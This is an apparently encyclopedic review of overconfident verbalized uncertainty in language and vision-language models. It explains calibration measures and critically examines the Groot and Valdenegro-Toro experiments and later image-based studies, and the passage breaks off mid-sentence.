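# Overconfident verbalized uncertainty in language and vision-language models

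## Asking a model how sure it is: methods and findings up to 2023

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further to answer questions. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model for both an answer and how likely that answer is to be right. The reply, such as "85%" or "almost certain", is the model's verbalized confidence, which some authors call verbalized uncertainty. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, can also state their confidence this way.

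A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is related to how often the model is right. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tested six language and vision-language models and concluded that they mostly stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Their work followed a few studies from 2022 and 2023 whose findings seem hard to reconcile at first.

### Stated confidence and token probability

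A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone with access to these probabilities can get the model's confidence in an answer without asking for it, by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens or, for a multiple-choice question, taking the probability of the chosen option. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

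Verbalized confidence is different from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, although the same mechanism produces both. The model generates a figure such as "85%" as text, and nothing in the mechanism forces that figure to match the probabilities.

One reason to ask a model to state its confidence is that token probabilities measure uncertainty over wordings, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability among them, so each can score low even when the model is sure of the claim. A stated confidence is meant to be about the claim itself, as when a person says a vaccine will probably work.

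The other reason is that commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned text without token probabilities, as Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) noted in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* A user could ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agreed, which multiplies the cost, or could simply ask the model for a number.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its mean confidence is higher than its mean accuracy, and underconfident when its mean confidence is lower.

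A model might answer 100 questions, with a stated confidence of 95% for 80 answers and 60% for the other 20. If 60 of the first group and 14 of the second are correct, its accuracy is 74%. Its mean confidence is (80 × 95 + 20 × 60) / 100 = 88%, so it is overconfident by 14 points.

That average conceals a cancellation. At 95% the model was right 75% of the time and so 20 points too confident, but at 60% it was right 70% of the time and so 10 points too modest. The expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes as the common measure of miscalibration, stops the two from offsetting each other. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

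ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Here that gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 points. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's own measure, the net calibration error, is based on keeping the signs, which recovers the 14 points and their direction.

Now suppose the model states 74% confidence for all 100 answers, 74 of which are correct. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the stated confidence can't help identify errors, because it is the same for the 26 wrong answers as for the right ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in a footnote to *Just Ask for Calibration* that even a system that guesses at random on two-way questions has a perfect ECE if it always reports 50%.

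The constant model lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones regardless of its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The constant model scores 0.5, and the original 100 answers score only about 0.52.

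The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 if stated at 95% and 0.36 if stated at 60%. The uninformative model that always states 74% still scores better than the original 100 answers, 0.192 against 0.226, because the original answers include 20 errors stated at 95%. A low ECE or Brier score therefore has to be read alongside a measure of discrimination.

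### Two studies from 2022

Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, could learn to express calibrated confidence in words, which it initially did poorly. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task, partly because GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic were so unlike a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not have helped. For each subtask, they drew 100 questions and used the share GPT-3 answered correctly as the confidence label. If GPT-3 got 19% of some type of rounding problem right, the training data paired every answer of that type with "19%". They then trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 such examples from the addition and subtraction group.

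The test was whether GPT-3's stated confidence remained informative on questions unlike those it was trained on. One test set asked for any number that met a condition, such as a prime below 208, and GPT-3 was much more accurate on these than on its training questions (median accuracy 65%, against 21%). Stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on this set, where lower is better, compared with 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a constant carried over from training. On multiplication and division, token probability scored best at 0.104, while stated confidence scored 0.155, slightly worse than the constant at 0.153.

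A model could learn to state a meaningful confidence, at least in arithmetic and in one question format. The skill carried over imperfectly, and on the easier test set the model's stated confidence stayed too low. Putting 50 examples into the prompt worked almost as well as the extra training, though for that experiment Lin and colleagues averaged over the model's five most likely confidence tokens. They took this result as a sign that GPT-3 already had the relevant information and only needed to learn to express it.

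In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, and calibration improved with model size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

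For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and the answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model assigned a probability above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall.

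Kadavath and colleagues also added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output separated trivia questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the AUROC was 0.624. In an early attempt, they had the model write this confidence as a percentage, but this brought no major gain and they set it aside. Their paper is good evidence that the models contained information about whether their answers would be correct, but much weaker evidence about what the models would have stated if asked.

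A short experiment in the same paper tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers commonly use to turn a raw model into a chat assistant by rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer. After this training, the model's token probabilities looked badly calibrated. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, largely corrected them on three tests. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had already found the same method surprisingly effective on earlier networks. Users who see only the model's text cannot apply this correction because they do not have the token probabilities.

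### Asking chat models directly, 2023

If RLHF makes token probabilities less reliable, a model's stated confidence might be a better guide. Tian and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which test for common misconceptions. The researchers could not access token probabilities for most of these models, so they estimated them by drawing ten answers to each question, grouping those that meant the same, and taking the largest group's share as the model's probability for that answer. To get verbalized confidence, they asked for either one guess with a probability or several guesses with a probability each, in the latter case keeping the guess the model rated most likely.

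| ECE (0 to 1, lower is better) | Probability estimated from ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ, ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| SciQ, GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA, ChatGPT | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

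Tian and colleagues reported that ECE often fell by about half. On trivia, a single stated guess was enough to achieve this. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, a single guess helped little, and most of the improvement came from making the model list alternatives first. With one guess, Claude 1 did worse than the sampling estimate on both sets, though only marginally on TruthfulQA. Asking ChatGPT for its probability in a second message, instead of together with the answer, raised its ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.340.

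Xiong and colleagues used a simpler prompt, asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and the open chat model Vicuna to read each question and give an answer and a confidence. The eight question sets covered arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and business ethics. Most of the stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and Xiong and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Mean ECE was 52.0 points for GPT-3, 46.1 for Vicuna, 43.6 for LLaMA 2, 37.7 for GPT-3.5 and 18.0 for GPT-4. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4, so even GPT-4's stated confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

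GPT-4's lower ECE can be misleading. On GSM8K, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence for every answer. Its ECE was only 6.4 points, but its confidence, like that of the constant model in the example above, gave no information about which answers were right. On the same problems, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80.3% and cut its ECE from 66 points to 10, while its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE fell because accuracy rose toward the stated confidence, even though that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking for several guesses, the method that Tian and colleagues favored, reduced ECE to 19.6 points with accuracy at only 22.8%, so the stated confidence must have fallen.

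The findings "better calibrated" in one paper and "overconfident" in the other are compatible, because one confidence signal can be better calibrated than another and still be overconfident. Tian and colleagues compared two signals with each other, while Xiong and colleagues compared one of them, stated confidence, with accuracy. The figures in *Just Ask for Calibration* fit this reading, since a single stated guess left an ECE of roughly 0.35 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA in all five models. (The paper's definition of ECE mentions a squared gap, so its values may not be comparable with those of other studies, but the errors are large on any reading.) The test questions also differed, as Tian and colleagues tested recall of facts, whereas most of the sets that Xiong and colleagues used call for reasoning or professional knowledge.

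The findings still conflict on a narrower point. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than its verbalized confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. But GPT-3 was an older model, and they read its token probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers, so neither result settles which signal is better for the models in the other study.

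*Exploring ChatGPT's accuracy and confidence in high-resource languages* (Pelucchi, 2023), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Valdenegro-Toro, was a smaller study whose prompt wording later work reused. Pelucchi gave ChatGPT 300 tweets to label as positive, negative or neutral and 300 multiple-choice common-sense questions in each of five European languages. Pelucchi entered the items by hand in blocks of 15 and asked ChatGPT to rate its confidence between 0 and 100%. ChatGPT never stated a confidence below 50%. On the English common-sense questions, it averaged 85.4% confidence and 70.0% accuracy. Across tasks and languages, the ECE ranged from about 10 to 22 points.

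Pelucchi also checked whether discarding the less confident answers would improve accuracy. Thresholds up to about 70% made no difference, so in that range higher stated confidence did not indicate a better answer. With 300 items per task and language, some confidence bins held very few answers, so the thesis is weak evidence about the extremes of the scale. Consistent with its general finding, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) observed exaggerated confidence in GPT-3.5 across a diverse set of languages, including some with few digital resources. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro modeled their prompts on Pelucchi's and tested more models, more tasks and, for the first time in this line of work, photographs.

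## The experiments of Groot and Valdenegro-Toro

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, of the University of Groningen, tested four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM 2. They also tested two vision-language models that had recently been released, GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. They ran each model once on each of its tasks.

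### Tasks and prompts

To test the language models, the researchers drew 100 random items from each of three public datasets. SST2 contains phrases from film reviews, which the model had to label positive or negative. GSM8K contains math word problems. CoNLL 2003 contains sentences in which the model had to tag each word as part of the name of a person, organization, place or something else, or as not part of a name.

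The researchers developed the prompts by trial and error, starting from Pelucchi's wording. Each prompt contained a task description, an instruction to "rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%", and a required reply format, such as "Positive (80%)". The models received sentiment phrases five at a time and all other items one at a time. The researchers repeated the instructions every ten rounds because the models tended to lose track of them. LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 needed several reminders per sentence to tag names, so the researchers dropped them from that task.

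To test the vision-language models, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro built a new dataset, Japanese Uncertain Scenes (JUS). It has 39 photographs that Valdenegro-Toro owned and had not put online, so the models could not have seen them in training. Some questions are about where a photo was taken or what it shows, and many require a count. Several are trick questions, such as one about the number of sushi pieces in a picture of sushi drawings. For seven questions, such as how many birds are in a large flock, the ideal response in the answer key is no answer and 0% confidence.

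The results for all twelve pairings of model and task are below. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and a negative net calibration error (NCE) means overconfidence.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 3.55 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA 2 | 91.0 | 80.6 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
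| Sentiment | PaLM 2 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Math | GPT-4 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 7.20 | −6.80 |
| Math | GPT-3.5 | 25.0 | 99.8 | 74.8 | −74.8 |
| Math | LLaMA 2 | 43.0 | 94.7 | 51.7 | −51.7 |
| Math | PaLM 2 | 56.0 | 99.6 | 43.6 | −43.6 |
| Names | GPT-4 | 95.3 | 97.9 | 2.53 | −2.58 |
| Names | GPT-3.5 | 82.7 | 95.5 | 12.7 | −12.7 |
| Photographs | GPT-4V | 51.2 | 62.6 | 11.3 | −11.3 |
| Photographs | Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0 | 88.4 | 38.4 | −38.4 |

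Mean confidence exceeded accuracy in eight of the twelve model-task pairings, by 2.6 to 74.8 points. On sentiment, three models were underconfident by 10 to 14 points, and GPT-3.5's mean confidence almost matched its accuracy. The overconfident majority depends on the choice of tasks. Without the math problems, models would be overconfident in only four of the remaining eight pairings.

### The net calibration error

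Groot and Valdenegro-Toro defined the NCE with the same bins and weights as ECE but kept the sign of each gap:

NCE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × (accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin)

The bins turn out to make no difference. A bin's accuracy times its number of answers is the number of right answers in it, and its mean confidence times the same number is the sum of its stated confidences. Added up over all bins, these give the total number of right answers and the total stated confidence, wherever the bin boundaries lie. Dividing both by the number of answers leaves:

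NCE = mean accuracy − mean confidence

Every row of the table matches this, apart from rounding. For example, GPT-4 on sentiment has 92.0 − 78.5 = 13.5. The previous section's example of 100 answers, with 74% accuracy and 88% mean confidence, has an NCE of −14.

Psychologists had used this quantity for decades with the opposite sign. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, measured people's overconfidence as their mean assessed probability minus the proportion they got right. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, define their over/underconfidence score in the same way. The NCE therefore adds nothing to a table that already has accuracy and mean confidence, though it is convenient to have next to the ECE. The two are equal in size when all the bins err in the same direction, as they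 did for GPT-3.5 on math. When the ECE is larger, as for LLaMA 2 on sentiment, the model was overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. (The ECE can never be the smaller of the two, so the values for GPT-4 on names, 2.53 and 2.58, must contain a small slip.)

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro warn that a model with an NCE of zero is not necessarily well calibrated, and give the example of a hypothetical model with an NCE of zero and an ECE of 60.

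Their paper also misprints both formulas, dividing by the number of bins instead of the number of answers. Anyone using the printed formulas with ten bins and 100 answers would calculate GPT-3.5's error on math as 748 points instead of 74.8. *Confidence is Key*, Groot's bachelor thesis on which the paper is based, gives the correct formulas, and the published results match those.

### Math without working

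The three largest gaps come from the math task, where the prompt included the instruction "do not provide any intermediate steps", so the models had to produce the final number at once. The task's GSM8K problems take roughly two to eight steps to solve, according to *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025).

The paper prints five of the math problems with the models' answers, and GPT-3.5 got all five wrong, each time with 100% confidence. In one problem, a driver with $350 fills a truck's 150-liter tank, which already contains 38 liters, with fuel that costs $3 a liter. The driver should get $14 in change, but GPT-3.5 answered 304.

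GPT-3.5's overall accuracy of 25% is close to the 28% that Xiong and colleagues measured before step-by-step reasoning raised it sharply, so the ban on steps probably explains most of the low accuracy. A calibrated model that could not work out the answer would still have stated low confidence. But the 75-point gap measures GPT-3.5's overconfidence when it has to answer immediately, not its overconfidence on math in general.

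GPT-4's 93% accuracy is harder to explain. Xiong and colleagues found an ECE of 31 points for GPT-4 on GSM8K with a prompt that did not ask for steps. If GPT-4 was overconfident there, as models generally were in their tests, its accuracy cannot have been much above 69%. The choice of problems may be one reason for the difference. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, and Groot and Valdenegro-Toro list item numbers up to 7,457, so they must have sampled from the training set. Some of these problems and their solutions may have been in GPT-4's own training data. That would have raised its accuracy and made its near-total confidence look better justified than it would be on new problems.

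At least one of GPT-4's seven errors is also debatable. The question is how much Lily has spent by 2021 if she has bought one $20 plant a year since 1989. The dataset's answer is $640, for 32 plants. GPT-4 answered $660, which is correct if she bought a plant in both 1989 and 2021.

### Confidence by type of task

GPT-4's accuracy was similar on sentiment (92%) and math (93%), but its mean stated confidence was 78.5% on sentiment and 99.8% on math. It was therefore underconfident on sentiment and overconfident on math.

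The other models show the same pattern. On sentiment, the four models' average stated confidence was between 77% and 81%, although their accuracy ranged from 77% to 92%. On math, their stated confidence was between 95% and 100%, with accuracy from 25% to 93%. GPT-3.5 was more confident on math than on sentiment, although it was right a quarter of the time on math and three-quarters of the time on sentiment.

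This makes the two best-looking results less impressive. GPT-3.5 seems well calibrated on sentiment, but it stated about the same confidence as the three more accurate models, and its accuracy happened to match that confidence. With only 100 items, its accuracy is also uncertain by several points in either direction. GPT-4 seems fairly well calibrated on math because GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 all stated nearly 100% confidence, and only GPT-4 was accurate enough to come close.

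People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which Juslin and colleagues call the hard-easy effect. Difficulty alone cannot explain GPT-4's shift, because the two tasks were about equally easy for it. The type of question may matter more. A math problem has one answer, whereas some of the sentiment items are fragments, such as ", and to her inventive director", that might leave a person unsure too.

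The name-tagging examples support the same conclusion. In the five sentences the paper prints, GPT-4 stated 99% confidence for every word it tagged as not part of a name, 95% for every place and 90% for every organization. Its confidence depended only on the tag, and it gave the same 95% to the one word it got wrong, an abbreviation for Illinois, as to the places it got right. Five sentences are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest how a model can have a low calibration error without judging individual answers.

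The accuracy figures for this task are also easy to misread, because most words are not names. In those five sentences, 46 of the 54 words belong to no name, so a program that labeled every word as not part of a name would be right 85% of the time. Over the whole task, GPT-3.5 was right 82.7% of the time.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro did not report AUROC or another standard measure of discrimination. The closest they came was testing the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, which they note is probably because so few bins contained any answers. Several were exactly 1 or −1 with a p-value of 1, as happens when only two bins contain answers, because a straight line always fits two points. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the models' average confidence, but very little about whether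 the models were less confident in their wrong answers.

A further sentiment task measures how accurately the models rate sentiment, not how confident they are. The models rated 100 sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. GPT-4 came closest, with an average error of 0.086, and LLaMA 2 was furthest off at 0.14. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro take GPT-3.5's good score as a sign of good uncertainty estimation. But the prompt did not ask the models for their confidence, as Groot acknowledges, and a model that rates a sentence 0.5 can be quite sure that the sentence is neutral.

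### The photographs

On JUS, the two vision-language models were about equally accurate, at 51.2% and 50.0%, but Gemini Pro Vision stated a mean confidence of 88.4% and GPT-4V only 62.6%. Their similar accuracy makes this the cleanest comparison of two models in the study, and GPT-4V was clearly less overconfident.

It is less certain that GPT-4V was overconfident at all. Three of the photographs have two questions each, which makes 42 questions. The figures may cover only 41, because they are identical in the thesis, which had 38 photographs, and 21 right answers out of 41 is 51.2%. If about 42 questions were asked and half were answered correctly, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 42), or 7.7 points. This is a rough calculation that is not in the paper. GPT-4V's gap of 11.3 points is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. Gemini Pro Vision's gap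 of 38.4 points is five standard errors, far more than chance would be likely to produce.

The treatment of refusals also affects GPT-4V's score. When asked to count the birds in a flock, GPT-4V replied that an exact count was not feasible and gave 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 with 80% confidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro count the refusal as perfect calibration, since both confidence and accuracy are zero. They see it as a sign of self-awareness, and it is the more useful reply. But each refusal scored this way lowers the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that refused every question at 0% confidence would get a perfect score. If GPT-4V had refused seven of 41 questions, its average gap on the 34 it answered would be 13.6 points instead of 11.3.

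GPT-4V was sometimes overconfident. Shown a photo with five octopuses, it answered one, and Gemini Pro Vision answered two, both with 100% confidence. The paper labels another answer underconfident, in which GPT-4V correctly placed a photo in Hiroshima with 90% confidence. That label is a mistake, because a calibrated model should be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a single correct answer doesn't show underconfidence.

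The researchers chose difficult questions, which limits how far the result extends to ordinary photographs. Question selection also matters in studies of people. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of general-knowledge questions and found that overconfidence differed between representative samples of questions and questions that researchers had selected, and that difficulty alone did not explain the difference. JUS is a good test of whether a model lowers its confidence when it should, but it cannot measure a vision-language model's average overconfidence in everyday use.

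### Counting with a margin of error

For six of the counting questions, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also asked for the uncertainty in two other forms. One prompt requested a range that the model was 95% confident contained the true number. The other requested a mean and a standard deviation, a measure of spread. For a normal distribution, the true value should lie within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time. The paper prints the answers for five of the six photographs:

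| Objects | True count | GPT-4V, 95% range | Gemini Pro Vision, 95% range | GPT-4V, mean ± SD | Gemini Pro Vision, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desserts | 20–30 | 0–2 | 11–17 | 4.5 ± 2 | 10.5 ± 1.5 |
| Sushi pieces | 201 | 155–159 | 155–165 | 230 ± 10 | 96.3 ± 1.5 |
| Octopuses | 5 | 1–1 | 1–1 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Shrine plaques | 30–35 | 99–121 | 37–47 | 36 ± 5 | 56 ± 5 |
| Lamps | 23 | 12–22 | 15–19 | 24 ± 3 | 15 ± 2 |

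(The paper numbers the fourth row as a different photograph, but its place in the list and its true count fit the plaques.)

None of the ten 95% ranges contains the true count. If the misses were independent, a calibrated model would miss all five photographs only about three times in ten million, so the ranges were too narrow for these pictures. With only five photographs, the result may not generalize to other pictures, especially since the researchers picked these for their difficulty.

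The means and standard deviations were only slightly better. The range within one standard deviation of the mean includes the true count in two of ten cases, GPT-4V's plaques and lamps, both of which its 95% ranges had missed. For the plaques, GPT-4V estimated about 36 in reply to one prompt and around 110 in reply to the other. Because each prompt was run only once, it is impossible to tell whether the form of the question caused the difference or GPT-4V's estimates would have varied anyway. In either case, a model whose estimates for the same photo differ by a factor of three should state a much wider range than 99 to 121.

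The paper is inconsistent about how much weight to give these results. In the appendix, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro call the analysis of means and standard deviations a proof of concept, because it used only six prompts, and exclude it from their conclusions. But in the abstract, they list poor calibration on both kinds of numerical estimate among their findings.

### Limits and open questions

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro acknowledge several limitations. Most stated confidences were so high that some bins held very few answers, which makes the calibration plots unreliable in places. They ran each task only once per model, so they could not measure how much the results vary between chats. They tested a small selection of models and tasks, and JUS is small, although they believe it still reveals fundamental problems.

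The experiments also leave two questions open. The first is whether GPT-4 was better calibrated than the other language models or only more accurate. The results suggest it was only more accurate, because GPT-4 had a lower calibration error than GPT-3.5 on math and names, where both models stated very high confidence, but a higher one on sentiment, where neither did. The second is whether step-by-step reasoning, which the math prompt ruled out, would improve stated confidence as well as accuracy. Xiong and colleagues had already found mixed results on this with GPT-3.5 on the same dataset.

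## Images and numerical ranges: larger tests of the same claim

The 2024 paper had very little data on photographs (about 42 questions) and counting ranges (it printed ten at the 95% level). Later studies tested both with more questions and newer models.

### Damaged photographs

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested whether stated confidence falls when a picture becomes harder to see. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs from a public dataset, and 29 hard questions and 13 counting questions from JUS. They made 15 damaged copies of each photograph by applying Gaussian noise (random speckle), defocus blur and JPEG compression at five strengths each. GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus answered every question on the original and all 15 copies, and the researchers checked the more than 3,700 answers by hand.

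On the easy questions, mean confidence was higher than accuracy for every model and every type and strength of damage. As the damage increased, accuracy fell slightly while confidence stayed fairly stable. The ECE therefore rose, though only a little for blur and compression. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly with all three types of damage.

In one example, Claude 3 Opus named a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence when the photo was sharp. As the blur increased, it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", and its confidence fell from 80% to 70%. At the fourth blur level, it wrongly placed the photo at Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence rose to 75%.

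Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from the scoring. The 2024 paper had counted a refusal at 0% confidence as perfect calibration. Excluding refusals removes that advantage, but a model that refuses the least readable pictures is then scored only on the others. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on both the easy and the hard questions, but it also refused the hard ones far more often than the other two models did. Its lower ECE may therefore partly reflect which questions it answered.

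For the counting questions, the researchers asked for 95% ranges, as in the 2024 paper. Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, should have been 95% but was mostly below 25%, or at most three of the 13 questions. Damage to the photographs made no consistent difference, because the models already failed on the originals. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were too narrow. The models also rarely refused to answer, although one question, about bamboo trees whose trunks are out of view, has no correct answer. GPT-4V refused in 9 of 208 attempts, Gemini Pro Vision in 2 and Claude 3 Opus in none.

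The study is a follow-up from Valdenegro-Toro's group, with two of the same models and the same JUS questions, so it is not an independent replication. The 3,700 answers come from only 78 questions, and 16 versions of one photograph provide less evidence than 16 different photographs would. The study's main contribution is the comparison within each question. When the researchers removed information from the picture, the models' confidence did not fall enough.

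### Larger image benchmarks

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, a different group (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran a much broader test. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow users' requests, with reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 reasons mainly in text, while its successors o3 and o4-mini can also use the image as part of their reasoning.

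The table shows some of the results on two benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has difficult questions about images from many academic subjects. IsoBench presents the same problem as either an image or text, for example a mathematical function as a graph or an equation.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | IsoBench ECE, image | IsoBench ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
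| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 78B | 55.1% | 0.387 | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

The first three models, all instruction-tuned, were poorly calibrated on MMMU-Pro. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but Xuan and colleagues' calibration curves for MathVision, a set of visual math problems, show overconfidence at most confidence levels. GPT-4.1 answered 43.0% of those problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.535. If it was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence was about 96.5%, similar to the near-total confidence of the 2024 models on written math problems.

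On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only 3.3 points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was about a fifth as large, so higher accuracy cannot explain its low ECE. Its advantage was smaller on MathVista, a visual math benchmark, where it had an ECE of 0.242 at 50% accuracy. Xuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning with images improves calibration. However, o3 and o4-mini were the only tested models that reason this way, and both are closed models from one company, so some other part of their training could be responsible.

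On IsoBench, every model in the table except o3 had a higher ECE with images than with text, although the content was the same. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. Xuan and colleagues explain that the text versions were fairly easy for the models, which did worse on the images but often remained highly confident. With the damaged photographs, too, confidence did not fall along with accuracy.

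Xuan and colleagues also tried to improve calibration with a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in the description. It then answers the question and states its confidence in the answer, taking its confidence in the description into account. On the image version of IsoBench, this cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.431 to 0.365 and that of the 7B version from 0.467 to 0.424. The larger model's accuracy rose by 3.3 points, which could account for about half of its 6.6-point improvement in ECE. A simpler method, asking the model to reconsider its answer before stating its confidence, gave ECEs of 0.402 and 0.436, respectively.

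Additional training has improved calibration more than prompting has. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that training reduced the ECE of the newer Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 on 13 benchmarks and also improved accuracy.

### Stated and internal confidence in small models

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they could not compare them with stated confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, made this comparison on two open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about two billion parameters. The models answered four-option questions about 100 photographs of food, first undamaged and then with six kinds of damage at three strengths.

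SmolVLM rarely gave a confidence. Qwen2-VL-2B's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest pictures, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, no better than guessing, but its mean stated confidence was still 0.87.

Ferdous concludes that Qwen2-VL-2B's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, while the AUROC of its stated confidence was typically near 0.5, or chance. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The model was 99% accurate on about 100 undamaged photographs, so the AUROC there depends on a single error. Under strong glare it made about 13 errors, and token probability was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.69 for stated confidence. Errors were most common in the darkest pictures, where almost four in five answers were wrong. Neither signal was much help there, with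 an AUROC of 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for token probability.

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on images and questions altered to be less clear, measuring uncertainty from token probabilities and repeated answers. Changes in these measures only weakly tracked the errors that the alterations caused, which is also reason for caution about internal signals.

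Ferdous acknowledges that the near-constant stated confidence may partly be due to the prompt. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) compares three wordings on two other small models, with pictures in simulated fog. With visibility of about two meters, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time and InternVL3.5-2B 26%:

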